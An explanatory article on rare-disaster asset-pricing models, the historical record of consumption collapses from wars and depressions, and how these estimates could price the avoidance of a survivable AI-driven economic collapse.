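# Rare-disaster asset-pricing models and the value of avoiding a survivable AI-driven economic collapse

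## The equity premium puzzle and the rare-disaster explanation

Rare-disaster models of asset prices assume that a whole economy runs a small risk, every year, of losing a large part of its consumption. Economists use them to explain why stocks have earned so much more than short-term government bills. Rietz (1988) proposed this explanation in *The Equity Risk Premium*, and Barro (2006) revived it in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* with evidence from the world wars and the Great Depression. If fear of collapse accounts for stock returns, economists can use those returns to measure the fear and calculate how much income a society would give up to eliminate the risk. The calculation does not depend on what causes the collapse, so in principle it also applies to one caused by artificial intelligence.

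In this literature, a consumption disaster is a fall in a country's real consumption per person of at least 10 or 15 percent, depending on the study, over consecutive years. The disaster size, b, is the fraction of consumption lost, so b = 0.3 means a 30 percent fall. The annual probability that a disaster begins is p.

### Collapses that people survive

A survivable AI collapse is an AI-caused fall in consumption on that scale that nearly everyone lives through. For example, attackers with capable AI systems might disable power grids or payment networks for long enough to halt the production that depends on them. If an outage stopped half of all production for three months, the year's output would be an eighth smaller, which exceeds the 10 percent threshold.

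Another route is a crash of the AI investment boom. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describing a world economy "standing on one leg, on the AI leg". In October 2026 the IMF estimated the effects if investors lost faith in AI profits. World GDP would be 1.1 percent lower by 2028 and US output 1.8 percent lower, partly because households spend less when their shares lose value, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). The IMF does not present this as a forecast, and it names runaway AI programs and devastating cyberattacks as other possible shocks to confidence, as 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) relays from the *Wall Street Journal*. Losses of this size fall far short of a disaster. The IMF expects world output to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, so a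 shortfall of 1.1 percent by 2028 would slow growth without reversing it. A crash would have to spread through banks and employment, as the crash of 1929 did, to be comparable to the events Barro studied.

The third route is an abrupt loss of labour income. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates saves on wages that also paid for other firms' goods, so total demand falls linearly as the average rate of automation rises. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses as an economy approaches full automation only if the set of tasks that still need people shrinks faster than better tools and a more productive economy can together raise what those tasks earn. Even then, total output may be rising. Average consumption falls only if nobody spends what the workers have lost, and it can hold steady while most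 households grow poor. A model with one representative household, which nearly all of the disaster literature uses, cannot represent that case.

Economic models of AI risk tend to allow only two outcomes, prosperity or extinction, which leaves out a survivable collapse. Extinction is so bad that even a small chance of it dominates the results. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even small risks. Spare transformers for the power grid might keep a bad year from becoming a depression, but they do little to prevent extinction, so they are worth almost nothing in a two-outcome model. Valuing them requires a model that also prices the outcomes between prosperity and extinction.

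### Why stocks should pay more than bills

The equity premium is the average return on stocks minus the average return on short-term government bills. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, measured it for the United States from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, stocks returned 6.98 percent a year and bills 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 percentage points with a standard error of 1.76.

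Saying that stocks are riskier does not fully explain their higher average return, because the premium on an asset depends on when it does badly. People buy fire insurance even though it loses money on average, because it pays out when they have lost their house and need the money most. An asset whose returns vary widely but are unrelated to how well off its owner is should earn little or no premium. Stocks should earn one to the extent that they do badly when consumption is low and an extra dollar is worth more than usual. Because this is the opposite of what insurance does, people will hold stocks only at a low price, which means a high average return.

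To say how much more the dollar is worth, economists usually assume power utility. The utility of consuming C is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or the logarithm of C when γ = 1. The parameter γ is relative risk aversion: how strongly people dislike proportional gambles over consumption. Under this formula an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ), so its value climbs as consumption falls, and climbs faster when γ is high. Suppose consumption in a normal year is 1 and a crash would halve it.

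| γ | Utility gained by avoiding the halving | Value of an extra dollar after the halving, relative to a normal year | Share of one year's consumption worth paying to remove a 1 percent chance of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2 times | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4 times | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.33 | 16 times | 2.2% |

Someone indifferent to risk would put the gain at 0.5 and pay 0.5 percent, the expected loss. The last column is for a crash that lasts one year.

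Mehra and Prescott put this household into a simple economy with one productive asset, often pictured as a fruit tree. The household eats all the fruit, and a share of stock is a claim to the tree. They let consumption growth take two values, chosen to match the American average of 1.8 percent a year, its standard deviation of 3.6 percent and its slight tendency to reverse from one year to the next. Consumption grows by about 5.4 percent in a good year and falls by 1.8 percent in a bad one. The equity premium is hard to explain in this model because the bad year is so mild. With γ at 4, a fall of 1.8 percent makes an extra dollar worth about 7.5 percent more than if consumption had stood still, whereas a halving would make it worth sixteen times as much. Poor stock returns in the bad year therefore matter little to the household.

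They then searched every γ up to 10 and every degree of impatience, keeping only cases where bills returned between 0 and 4 percent. The largest premium they found was 0.35 percent. Allowing rarer and larger swings with the same variance raised it to 0.39 percent. It rose by less than 0.1 percentage points when shareholders received only the volatile tenth of output left after fixed claims were paid.

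Mehra and Prescott regarded a γ of 10 as a generous upper limit, since the studies they reviewed mostly put it between 1 and 2. Their 2003 paper, *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, used a smoother version of the model to show that the premium is roughly γ times the variance of consumption growth. That variance is 0.00125, so matching the data takes a γ of about 48. A person with that much risk aversion would turn down a coin toss between permanently doubling their consumption and permanently losing 1.5 percent of it. A high γ also makes the model's interest rate too high. At γ = 10, the premium is still only 1.4 percent, but the return on bills rises to 12.7 percent, because households that dislike uneven consumption want to borrow against a richer future, which pushes up interest rates.

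### Rietz's crash and the American record

Rietz kept the model but added a third kind of year, a crash, to the good and poor ones. A crash has a small chance of following any ordinary year and never follows another crash. Growth then returns to normal, but from a lower level, so the loss lasts. The possibility of a crash moves the returns on both stocks and bills toward those observed. Shareholders want a high average return for bearing the risk, while demand for bills, which still pay in a crash, pushes their return down. A long run of high stock returns without a crash can then be explained as compensation for a risk that did not materialize, like an insurer's profits in years without a fire.

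Rietz tried crashes of three sizes and looked for parameter combinations that gave an equity premium of 5 to 7 percent with bills returning under 3 percent.

| What happens to output in the crash year | Chance of a crash per year | γ required | Years of average growth to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 0.02% to 0.4% | 9.0 down to 4.7 | 38 |
| Falls by a quarter | 0.8% to 1.4% | 10 down to about 8 | 16 |
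| Almost all of it is lost | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1.6 down to 1.0 | 255 |

Within each row, explaining the premium takes less risk aversion as the crash becomes more likely. The size of the crash matters even more. The near-total loss explains the premium with a modest γ, even at a probability of one in a thousand or less.

How well the model fits the United States depends on which row of the table applies. Rietz likened the halving to the Great Depression, when industrial production per person fell to 52 percent of its 1929 level. Household consumption per person fell much less, to 78 percent. In the model people consume everything the economy produces, so consumption seems the better comparison, and the middle row is closest to it. In that row γ has to be at least 8, close to the ceiling, and the crash can't be much less likely. When the yearly chance of a 25 percent crash was 0.7 percent or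 lower, the largest premium Rietz could get was 0.27 percent. The comparison also favors the model by treating a four-year slump as a one-year crash.

Mehra and Prescott replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The equity risk premium* (1988), that the rare-disaster explanation did not resolve the puzzle. They wrote that more historical evidence was "needed for it to be taken seriously" (quoted in Barro and Ursua, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, 2011), and that someone had to identify the possible disasters and measure how their probability changed over time. In 2003 they objected more specifically that the theory needed a 1-in-100 chance of a 25 percent fall in consumption, and the American data contained no such fall. The theory also implied that real interest rates should have risen after the Second World War as fear of another depression, probably high just after the war, faded.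 Rates should have responded similarly to fear of nuclear war around the Cuban missile crisis. Mehra and Prescott found that rates had not moved that way. Discussing financial crises more generally, they added that governments in trouble often default or inflate away their debts, so bonds may not protect investors. If bills lose value alongside stocks, the gap between their returns should narrow.

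Barro thought economists had set Rietz aside mainly for lack of evidence, so he looked for it outside the United States. A century of American data is only one draw from a process that may produce a catastrophe once in a lifetime. Over the same century, 35 countries had 60 falls in GDP per person of 15 percent or more, a chance of about 1.7 percent per country per year. The worst fall was 64 percent. By comparison, a 1-in-100 chance of a 25 percent fall looks rather mild. Pooling countries this way makes sense only if an American investor in, say, 1950 was right to think that what happened to Germany or Greece could happen to the United States, and a sceptic should question that assumption. Barro partly answered the remaining objections. His model allows for partial default on government bills, and he noted that expected real interest rates in the United States were low during major wars,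 as the theory predicts. That does not explain why rates failed to rise once the danger had passed.

### Risk and time

Power utility has a defect that matters more for valuing a disaster than for explaining the premium. It uses one parameter for both risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption between years. Risk aversion, γ, determines whether a person would accept a gamble over this year's consumption. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution, 1/θ, measures how willingly they would trade a lean year now for a better one later when both are certain. Power utility forces θ to equal γ, so a person who strongly dislikes risk must also strongly dislike uneven consumption over time, even when it is growing. Mehra and Prescott saw no fundamental economic reason for this link.

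The restriction produces odd predictions about stock prices. The price-dividend ratio, V, is the price of a claim to all future consumption divided by this year's consumption. With γ above 1, power utility implies that V rises when disasters become more likely. Households that strongly prefer smooth consumption respond to a bleaker future by trying to save more, which bids up the price of the only asset available. By the same logic, news of faster growth lowers stock prices. Barro (2007), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, therefore concluded that power utility "cannot work" and used a more general form, due to Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil, in which γ and θ are separate parameters. With γ at 3 or 4 and θ below 1, the model produces roughly the right equity premium, and bad news lowers stock prices.

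Separating γ from θ also matters for valuation. A disaster in these models lowers consumption in every later year as well, so the value of avoiding it depends partly on how people weigh distant years against the present, which θ governs. The equity premium in this version of the model depends on γ but not on θ, so a valuation has to take θ from another source.

### From stock returns to a price for AI risk

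Robert Lucas argued in 1987 that people would gain almost nothing if all fluctuations in a country's consumption disappeared. Barro objected that Lucas's model cannot reproduce the equity premium. He adopted Andrew Atkeson and Christopher Phelan's principle that economists should estimate the cost of uncertainty only with models that roughly match how asset markets price it. The probability and sizes of disasters come from the historical record, and one can then infer γ from the average returns on stocks and bills. Together with θ and the growth rate, these determine willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption people could give up every year from now on without being worse off once the risk is gone. Barro estimated that people would give up as much as 20 percent of GDP a year to remove all disaster risk, and about 1.5 percent to remove ordinary fluctuations.

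Applying the result to AI means keeping γ and θ, replacing p with q, the added yearly chance of an AI-driven collapse, and choosing a distribution of sizes for that collapse. The values of γ and θ are open to dispute. After reviewing the rival explanations, Mehra and Prescott suspected that the premium might not be a reward for risk, and pointed to changes in American taxes and pension rules that made stocks more valuable after 1960. If they are right, a γ chosen to make disasters explain the whole premium is too high, and so is any payment computed from it, whether to avoid a war or an AI collapse. Neither kind of evidence establishes q or the sizes of AI collapses. The wars and depressions of the last century show how large past collapses were, but not how likely an AI-driven one is, and a distribution of sizes borrowed from them is reliable only to the extent that an AI collapse would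 resemble a war.

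## The historical record of consumption collapses

Barro's 2006 count of 60 disasters, with an average fall of 29 percent, relied on GDP figures that the economic historian Angus Maddison had compiled for 35 countries. Those figures are weakest for the disaster years themselves, because governments often stop collecting statistics during wars and revolutions. When Barro and Ursúa went through Maddison's sources for *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), they found that he tended to fill the gaps with assumptions. He assumed that Belgian GDP followed French GDP through both world wars. For Mexico he drew a smooth trend from 1910 to 1919, which hid the economic effects of a revolution and a civil war.

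Barro and Ursúa rebuilt many of the series from whatever people had counted at the time. For Belgian output during the First World War, they combined figures for coal, iron and steel with the number of cattle and the malt that breweries imported. For German consumption around the same war, they added up quantities of particular goods, weighting each by its share of household spending. Their final dataset has annual figures from before 1914 to 2006 for consumption per person in 24 countries and GDP per person in 36. They looked for disasters from 1870 onward.

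Consumption has to be measured as well as GDP because the two can move in opposite directions during a war. In Britain, consumption per person fell by 17 percent in each world war while GDP rose slightly, mostly because of higher military spending. A count of disasters based only on GDP would leave out both episodes.

Barro and Ursúa measure consumption by consumer spending, which includes durable goods such as cars. A household that puts off buying a car still has the old one to drive, so the fall in its spending overstates its loss. They could separate durables from other spending in 28 crises. On average, spending on durables fell by 40 percent, spending on everything else fell by 15 percent, and total spending fell by 18 percent. Excluding durables tends to make less difference in the worst collapses, because durables were a small part of spending before the crisis, and once people stop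 buying them altogether, any further cuts have to come from food, clothing and services.

### Measuring a collapse from peak to trough

Barro and Ursúa identified disasters in a country's data by finding a year in which consumption peaked, following the series down to its lowest point, and dividing the fall by the peak level. They counted every fall of at least 10 percent as a disaster, however many years it took, which gives Germany four.

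| Peak | Trough | Fall in German consumption per person | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 1918 | 42.5% | First World War |
| 1922 | 1923 | 12.7% | Hyperinflation |
| 1928 | 1932 | 12.1% | Great Depression |
| 1939 | 1945 | 41.2% | Second World War |

German consumption fell by 41.2 percent between 1939 and 1945. Spread evenly over six years, that is a fall of about 8.5 percent a year, which would not reach the threshold in any single year. Barro's model treats the whole decline as one sudden drop, and the economist George Constantinides objected to this. German GDP fell further, by 74 percent between 1943 and 1946, from a peak that included war production that never reached households.

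Barro and Ursúa found 95 consumption disasters across the 24 countries, with an average size of 21.9 percent and an average length of 3.6 years. The 36 countries with GDP data had 152 disasters of about the same average size and length. They calculated the probability that a disaster begins by dividing the number of disasters by the number of years in which a country was not already in one. The consumption data cover 2,963 country-years, of which 343 belong to disasters and 2,620 are normal, so the probability is 95 divided by 2,620, or 3.6 percent a year.

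This is about twice Barro's original 1.7 percent, mainly because of the lower threshold. With the 2006 paper's threshold of a 15 percent fall in GDP, the new data give 1.9 percent. The estimated frequency of disasters therefore depends on the smallest fall counted.

| Smallest fall in consumption counted | Number of disasters | Probability per year | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 3.6% | 22% |
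| 15% | 59 | 2.2% | 28% |
| 20% | 36 | 1.3% | 35% |
| 30% | 20 | 0.7% | 43% |
| 40% | 11 | 0.4% | 51% |

The method measures each fall from the recorded peak, so a fall looks larger than it was if consumption was briefly high before the downturn or if a statistician overestimated it that year. As a check, Barro and Ursúa measured falls in a smoothed trend of each series, calculated using only current and past years. The number of consumption disasters dropped from 95 to 43, so many of the original 95 were short-lived or the product of poor data. The average size was about the same, at 23 percent.

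### How much of the severe end is war

Eleven of the 95 disasters reached 40 percent.

| Country | Peak to trough | Fall in consumption per person | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1936–1945 | 68.4% | Second World War |
| Japan | 1937–1945 | 63.9% | Second World War |
| France | 1938–1943 | 58.0% | Second World War |
| Netherlands | 1939–1944 | 54.5% | Second World War |
| Belgium | 1937–1942 | 53.0% | Second World War |
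| Spain | 1935–1937 | 46.1% | Spanish Civil War |
| Belgium | 1913–1917 | 44.5% | First World War |
| Netherlands | 1912–1918 | 44.0% | First World War |
| Germany | 1912–1918 | 42.5% | First World War |
| Germany | 1939–1945 | 41.2% | Second World War |
| Chile | 1972–1976 | 40.1% | Military takeover |

Only Chile's collapse happened outside a major war. Countries with shorter or more recently compiled records also had their collapses during major wars. Greek consumption fell by 64 percent between 1938 and 1944, but Barro and Ursúa left Greece out of the consumption count because its series begins only in 1938. Their 2011 survey added Russia, where consumption fell by 71 percent during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war, and by 58 percent in the Second World War. Turkish consumption fell by 49 percent in the First World War.

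Barro and Ursúa also repeated their analysis without war disasters, which they defined as those in countries that were themselves fighting. This removed 29 of the 95 disasters and left 66, with an average size of 17 percent and a probability of 2.4 percent a year. The average for the 29 war disasters works out at about 34 percent, twice as large. Excluding them has a large effect on any valuation, because γ then has to be about 9 instead of 3.5 to explain the equity premium.

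Even the 66 include some damage from war. The Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War, but its consumption still fell by 44 percent and its GDP by 26 percent, evidently because its neighbours and trading partners were fighting.

The worst peacetime cases are mostly Latin American. Besides its collapse in the 1970s, Chile lost 37 percent of its consumption in the Great Depression and 33 percent between 1981 and 1985. Peru lost 30 percent between 1987 and 1992, and Argentina 25 percent between 1998 and 2002. Rich countries have had few disasters since the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa counted nine, including four in Iceland that were partly due to trouble in the fishing industry. The largest outside Iceland was a 14 percent fall in Finland in the early 1990s.

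Several of these peacetime falls are smaller when durables are excluded. Chile's shrinks from 33 to 18 percent, and Finland's from 14 to 6 percent, which is too small to count as a disaster at either threshold. South Korea's fall in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 shrinks from 14 to just under 10 percent. The American fall in the Great Depression changes less, from 21 to 17 percent. A good part of the measured collapse in a modern financial crisis can therefore come from people delaying purchases of durables such as cars.

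Collapses can be severe even in peacetime. Russia's GDP fell by 48 percent between 1989 and 1998, during and after the end of communism. China's fell by about as much between 1936 and 1946, a period that included the Japanese invasion. Russia's factories were still standing, but the system that had coordinated them was gone. Of the cases in these data, Russia's may be the closest to an AI-driven collapse that disabled payments, logistics or public administration without destroying much physical capital. But it is only one case, and the 48 percent is a fall in output, which can fall by more or less than consumption.

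War also lowers consumption by diverting resources to fighting, which an AI collapse might not do. British consumption fell in both world wars for this reason, and when the fighting stopped, the country could use those resources for something else. A country that has lost the ability to produce has no such resources to redirect. The size of a wartime fall in consumption and the speed of the recovery are therefore poor guides to how much productive capacity a country has lost and how quickly it could replace it.

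### The influenza of 1918

A pandemic is in some ways a better comparison than a war for a survivable AI collapse, because it disrupts work and trade but leaves buildings intact and does not divert output to an army. The main candidate for such a comparison in the data is the influenza of 1918–20. Barro and Ursúa found eleven consumption disasters in the 1920s, with an average decline of 18 percent, and eight of them reached their lowest point in 1920 or 1921. American consumption fell by 16 percent between 1917 and 1921.

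Barro and Ursúa suggest that influenza may have contributed to these falls, but they do not claim to have separated its effect from that of the First World War's aftermath. The timing gives some reason to doubt that illness and fear of infection were the main cause. The deadliest wave of the epidemic came in the autumn of 1918, but consumption did not peak until 1919 in Denmark and Norway and 1920 in Sweden. Danish consumption then fell by 24 percent while GDP fell by only 4 percent, which is hard to explain by a shortage of healthy workers.

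These counts end in 2006, before Covid-19, so they include no pandemic that was measured with modern statistics and occurred outside a world war. They offer little basis for a separate pandemic estimate.

### How much of the loss is permanent

The peak-to-trough method measures the fall in consumption only to its lowest point, and in Barro's model the whole loss is permanent. If consumption later recovers, a disaster is less bad than its size suggests, and people would pay less to avoid it. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2010) therefore built a model in which disasters take several years and consumption can recover.

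They divided consumption into two main parts. Potential consumption, x, is the level to which consumption tends to return. The disaster gap, z, is the distance between potential and actual consumption. Leaving out normal growth and ordinary fluctuations, the model for year t is:

log C(t) = x(t) + z(t)

x(t) = x(t−1) + L(t)

z(t) = k·z(t−1) + S(t) − L(t)

L and S are shocks that occur only in disaster years. L is the lasting loss, which permanently changes potential consumption. S is the immediate loss, which lowers consumption at once and then fades, because only a fraction k of last year's gap carries over into this year. Subtracting L in the last line means the lasting loss does not affect consumption in the year it occurs, but lowers the level to which consumption eventually returns.

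Nakamura and colleagues estimated that S averages −0.111 and L averages −0.025 in each year of a disaster, and that k is 0.5, so half of the gap closes each year. With these averages, the equations give the following path for a six-year disaster.

| Year | Potential consumption, below the old trend | Actual consumption, below the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 7% | 20% |
| 6 (last year of the disaster) | 14% | 27% |
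| 7 | 14% | 21% |
| 8 | 14% | 17% |
| 10 | 14% | 15% |
| Long run | 14% | 14% |

Consumption growth after a disaster helps distinguish temporary losses from lasting ones. If consumption grows unusually fast for several years, most of the fall was temporary, and if it resumes its normal growth from a lower level, most of the fall was lasting. Disasters are too rare to estimate the split between them separately for each country, so Nakamura and colleagues assumed that the chance of a disaster, its typical size and the speed of recovery are the same in all countries and at all times.

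They identified 53 disasters in 24 countries since 1890. At its worst, consumption was on average 29 percent below where normal growth would have taken it, and in the long run it was 14 percent below. The 2013 journal version likewise reports that roughly half of the fall is later reversed. The average disaster lasts about six years, although half are over within four. These sizes include the growth that a country missed, so they are not directly comparable with peak-to-trough falls. The Great Depression in the United States, for instance, is a 26 percent disaster by this measure and a 21 percent fall from peak to trough.

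The average hides large differences between countries.

| Disaster | Largest shortfall | Lasting shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1940–1945 | 56% | 7% |
| Netherlands, 1940–1952 | 55% | 10% |
| Germany, 1940–1950 | 48% | 35% |
| Japan, 1940–1952 | 61% | 41% |
| Spain, 1930–1961 | 59% | 54% |
| Chile, 1972–1987 | 58% | 56% |
| Peru, 1977–1993 | 40% | 37% |
| United States, 1930–1935 | 26% | 14% |
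| South Korea, 1997–2004 | 23% | 18% |
| Argentina, 2000–2004 | 10% | 1% |

France made up almost all of its wartime loss, while Chile made up almost none of a peacetime loss of similar size. In the other recent peacetime disasters in the table, apart from Argentina's, most of the loss was permanent. Nakamura and colleagues cite a study of 190 countries between 1960 and 2001 in which Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena similarly found that GDP partly recovered after civil wars but not after financial crises and political shocks. Peacetime collapses thus seem shallower than wartime ones but harder to reverse. Applying the "half comes back" rule to an AI-driven financial crash or political breakdown could therefore understate the damage.

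Estimates of lasting loss also depend on what counts as normal growth. Nakamura and colleagues allowed each country's trend growth to change in 1946 and again in 1973. They estimated that Japan's potential consumption grew 7.5 percent a year between those dates, compared with 0.5 percent before. If part of that boom was recovery from the war, Japan's lasting loss was smaller than 41 percent. They point out that no comparable boom followed the First World War or the Great Depression, so fast growth is not a regular consequence of disasters. The boom after the Second World War could still have been partly recovery.

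People at the start of a disaster would know very little about which of these paths lay ahead. In the model, the standard deviation of consumption growth during a disaster is about 12 percent a year, several times its normal value. There is also an appreciable chance that consumption will still be less than half its normal level 20 to 25 years later.

### What the record can support about AI

Most of the 95 disasters belong to a few international events, so they are not 95 independent observations. Barro and Ursúa treated each country as a separate source of evidence when they calculated asset returns, and argued that this "may be approximately right" despite the shared causes. Nakamura and colleagues instead allowed for world disasters, which many countries enter together. They clearly identified three: the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War.

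They estimate that a world disaster has a 3.7 percent chance of beginning in any year, and that each country then has a 62 percent chance of being drawn in. In other years, a country has a 0.6 percent chance of entering a disaster by itself. A country's overall chance of entering a disaster is 2.8 percent a year, and about four fifths of that comes from world disasters. An AI collapse would probably be a world disaster, since companies in many countries use the same systems and depend on the same suppliers and investors.

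Three events are too few to estimate a probability precisely. If world disasters occur at random and independently, three in the 117 years from 1890 to 2006 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 7.5 percent for the annual rate. Adding more countries barely narrows that range, because they went through the same wars. It helps more with estimating the distribution of disaster sizes, since consumption fell 10 percent in Norway and 68 percent in Taiwan during the same war.

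The United States has had no consumption disaster since the Depression, but that record is compatible with pooling countries on the assumption that they share a common disaster risk. In the model of Nakamura and colleagues, a randomly chosen country has a 12 percent chance of going 72 years without a disaster, and the chance that at least one of 24 countries does so is about 60 percent. The American record could therefore be luck, but it could also reflect a lower risk in the United States.

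Missing data create a bias that is harder to correct. Malaysia and Singapore have figures from 1900 onward but none for much of the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa dropped both countries because keeping only their better years would make disasters look too rare, but dropping them still loses two probable collapses. With Russia, China, Turkey and Egypt added, the 2011 survey has 125 consumption disasters in 28 countries and 183 GDP disasters in 40. It is somewhat reassuring that the average sizes barely changed, at 21.6 percent for consumption and 20.8 percent for GDP. Barro and Ursúa think that 42 countries is close to the limit of what usable records allow, and South Africa and Egypt are the only African countries among them. Places where the state collapsed are the least likely to have kept national accounts, although their records would be among the most informative about an AI catastrophe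 that disabled governments.

Consumption per person also does not measure deaths. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and the figures cover only the living standards of the survivors. A survivable AI collapse with the same fall in consumption per person would therefore be a smaller catastrophe than the war.

None of the disasters for which Barro and Ursúa name a cause began with a new technology. They attribute these disasters to wars, revolutions, banking panics, debt and currency crises, failures of Iceland's fishing industry, and possibly influenza. The Icelandic cases show that an economy dependent on one industry can lose 10 to 25 percent of its consumption when that industry fails. But Iceland was a small country that could keep trading with an undamaged world.

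Many of the recovering countries had help from a large economy that had not collapsed. American consumption stayed fairly stable during the Second World War, and American output grew strongly. From 1948 the United States helped finance the rebuilding of Western Europe through the Marshall Plan, and it could supply machinery and food that Europe could not yet produce. The estimates of recovery include whatever this help contributed, and nobody has separated it out in these data. If an AI collapse struck all the large economies together, no country could give such help, and France's return to within 7 percent of its old path would be a poor precedent.

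## Risk aversion inferred from average stock and bill returns

Most estimates of the relative risk aversion, γ, needed to explain the equity premium with past disasters are between 3 and 6.4. The estimate depends on how the model treats the largest disasters and the recoveries that follow.

### The equity premium formula

Suppose an investor borrows a dollar at the bill rate and buys stocks with it. In an ordinary year the investor earns the premium. In a disaster, consumption falls by the fraction b, and in the model of Barro stock prices fall by the same fraction, because a share is a claim to consumption. The investor then loses b at a time when each dollar is worth (1−b)^(−γ) times as much as usual. The trade is only just worth making if the gain in ordinary years equals p times the average of b(1−b)^(−γ). Over all years, disasters included, stocks earn less than this by p times the average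 b. Ordinary ups and downs in consumption, with standard deviation σ, add a small further reward of γσ². Together these give

equity premium = γσ² + p[E(1−b)^(−γ) − E(1−b)^(1−γ) − E(b)],

where E stands for the average over disaster sizes. The first two terms in the bracket are the average of b(1−b)^(−γ), written out.

Barro set γ at 4, σ at 0.02 and p at 0.017. In the 60 GDP disasters he had collected, the average of (1−b)^(−4) is 7.69, the average of (1−b)^(−3) is 4.05 and the average b is 0.29. The premium is therefore

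4 × 0.02² + 0.017 × (7.69 − 4.05 − 0.29) = 0.0016 + 0.0570 = 0.059,

or 5.9 percent a year. Ordinary fluctuations contribute less than 0.2 percentage points of it.

If all 60 disasters had been of the average size, 29 percent, the result would be very different:

0.0016 + 0.017 × (3.94 − 2.79 − 0.29) = 0.016.

The disasters are as frequent as before and destroy as much on average, but the premium drops to 1.6 percent. Most of the 5.9 percent comes from the largest disasters, because a bigger fall takes more from the investor and also makes each lost dollar more valuable. The table shows how much a single disaster among the 60 adds to the premium.

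| Disaster size | Value of a dollar in the disaster, relative to normal | Added to the yearly premium, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.9 times | 0.004 |
| 29% | 3.9 times | 0.02 |
| 50% | 16 times | 0.21 |
| 64% | 60 times | 1.06 |

The largest fall in GDP per person in Barro's data, 64 percent, adds as much to the model's equity premium as 44 disasters of average size. The calibration therefore depends on a few wartime collapses.

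The premium that the formula has to match is lower than the gap between stock and bill returns. In 11 rich countries between 1880 and 2005, stocks returned 7.5 percent a year after inflation and bills 1.0 percent. The formula describes a business without debt, but companies borrow, which makes their shares riskier than the businesses themselves. If a company's debt is half the value of its shares, as in recent American data, the premium on the whole business is two thirds of the premium on the shares, or about 4.3 percent. Barro's γ of 4 produces a higher premium than that, and a γ of 3.5 comes closer, at 3.9 percent. Using 3.5 instead of 4 changes his estimate of what people would pay to remove disaster risk by about a third.

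### Why returns cannot separate γ from p

Lower values of γ can produce the same premium if disasters are more frequent.

| γ | Premium when p is 1.7% | p needed for a premium of 5.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| 3.5 | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | roughly 40% |

The premiums and the 4.1 percent come from Barro, and the other two probabilities follow from his premiums. He considered 4.1 percent unrealistically high. The later count of 3.6 percent a year doesn't contradict him, because it includes falls of 10 to 15 percent, which add almost nothing to the premium. By contrast, a p of 4.1 percent in the table would mean more than twice as many disasters of every size, including the worst.

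Since p multiplies the whole bracket, we can infer only their product from the premium. The same premium could reflect strong aversion to rare disasters or mild aversion to more common ones. The return on bills can't separate p from the bracket, because it also depends on people's impatience, which is unknown. Barro chose the rate of impatience that makes bills return 1 percent, so matching that figure does not test the model, as Barro and Ursua acknowledge. Independent estimates of p and the disaster sizes can come only from the historical record, which is why the long search for data on wars and depressions was necessary.

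An error in p distorts a valuation of an AI-driven collapse more than a valuation of all disaster risk. Suppose investors after 1945 feared a nuclear war that never came, and so thought disaster more likely than the historical record suggests. The calibration would then set p too low and γ too high, making investors seem more risk-averse than they were. In a valuation of all disaster risk, these two errors partly cancel. A valuation of an AI-driven collapse takes only γ from the calibration, so the estimated payment is too high.

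### Fitting a curve to disaster sizes

Averaging over recorded disasters assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst on record, and it misses collapses that left no records. Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, tried to correct for both problems by fitting a smooth curve to the sizes of the recorded disasters.

They described each disaster by z = 1/(1−b), the ratio of normal consumption to consumption in the disaster. A halving has a z of 2, and a 75 percent fall has a z of 4. They assumed that z follows a power law, with density

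f(z) = A·z^(−(α+1)),

where A is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this law, the chance that a disaster exceeds a given z is proportional to z^(−α). The tail exponent, α, thus says how fast large disasters become rare. If α is 4, a fall of at least 75 percent is 16 times rarer than a fall of at least 50 percent.

Barro and Jin used 99 consumption disasters from 24 countries, a slightly corrected version of the earlier list of 95. They counted falls of at least 9.5 percent, which rounds to 10, and p was 3.8 percent a year. They estimated α by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed disaster sizes most probable. A single power law gave an α of 6.27 and a γ of 3.97, but it fitted the large disasters badly. It implies that two or three of the 99 would cut consumption by half or more, but five did.

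They therefore allowed the exponent to differ above and below a cutoff, and estimated the cutoff along with the exponents. The estimated cutoff is a fall of 27.5 percent, with 77 disasters below it and 22 above. The exponent is 10.10 for the smaller disasters and 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.66 to 6.14) for the larger ones. This curve implies about five halvings, in line with the record.

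They then estimated the γ that produces a premium of 5 percent, their debt-adjusted figure for 17 countries. The estimate was 3.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.16 to 4.15. For GDP disasters, it was 2.75, with an interval of 2.04 to 4.21. Using the recorded disaster sizes directly, without fitting a curve, requires a γ of about 3.5.

The curve lowers the estimate of γ because it allows for disasters worse than any in the data. At a γ of 3, the recorded disasters yield a premium of only about 3.2 percent, while the curve yields 5 percent. About half of that 5 percent comes from falls in consumption of more than 68 percent, the largest in the sample, even though the fitted curve puts fewer than one disaster in a hundred in that range. The estimate of 3 therefore depends on the power law continuing to hold beyond the observed range.

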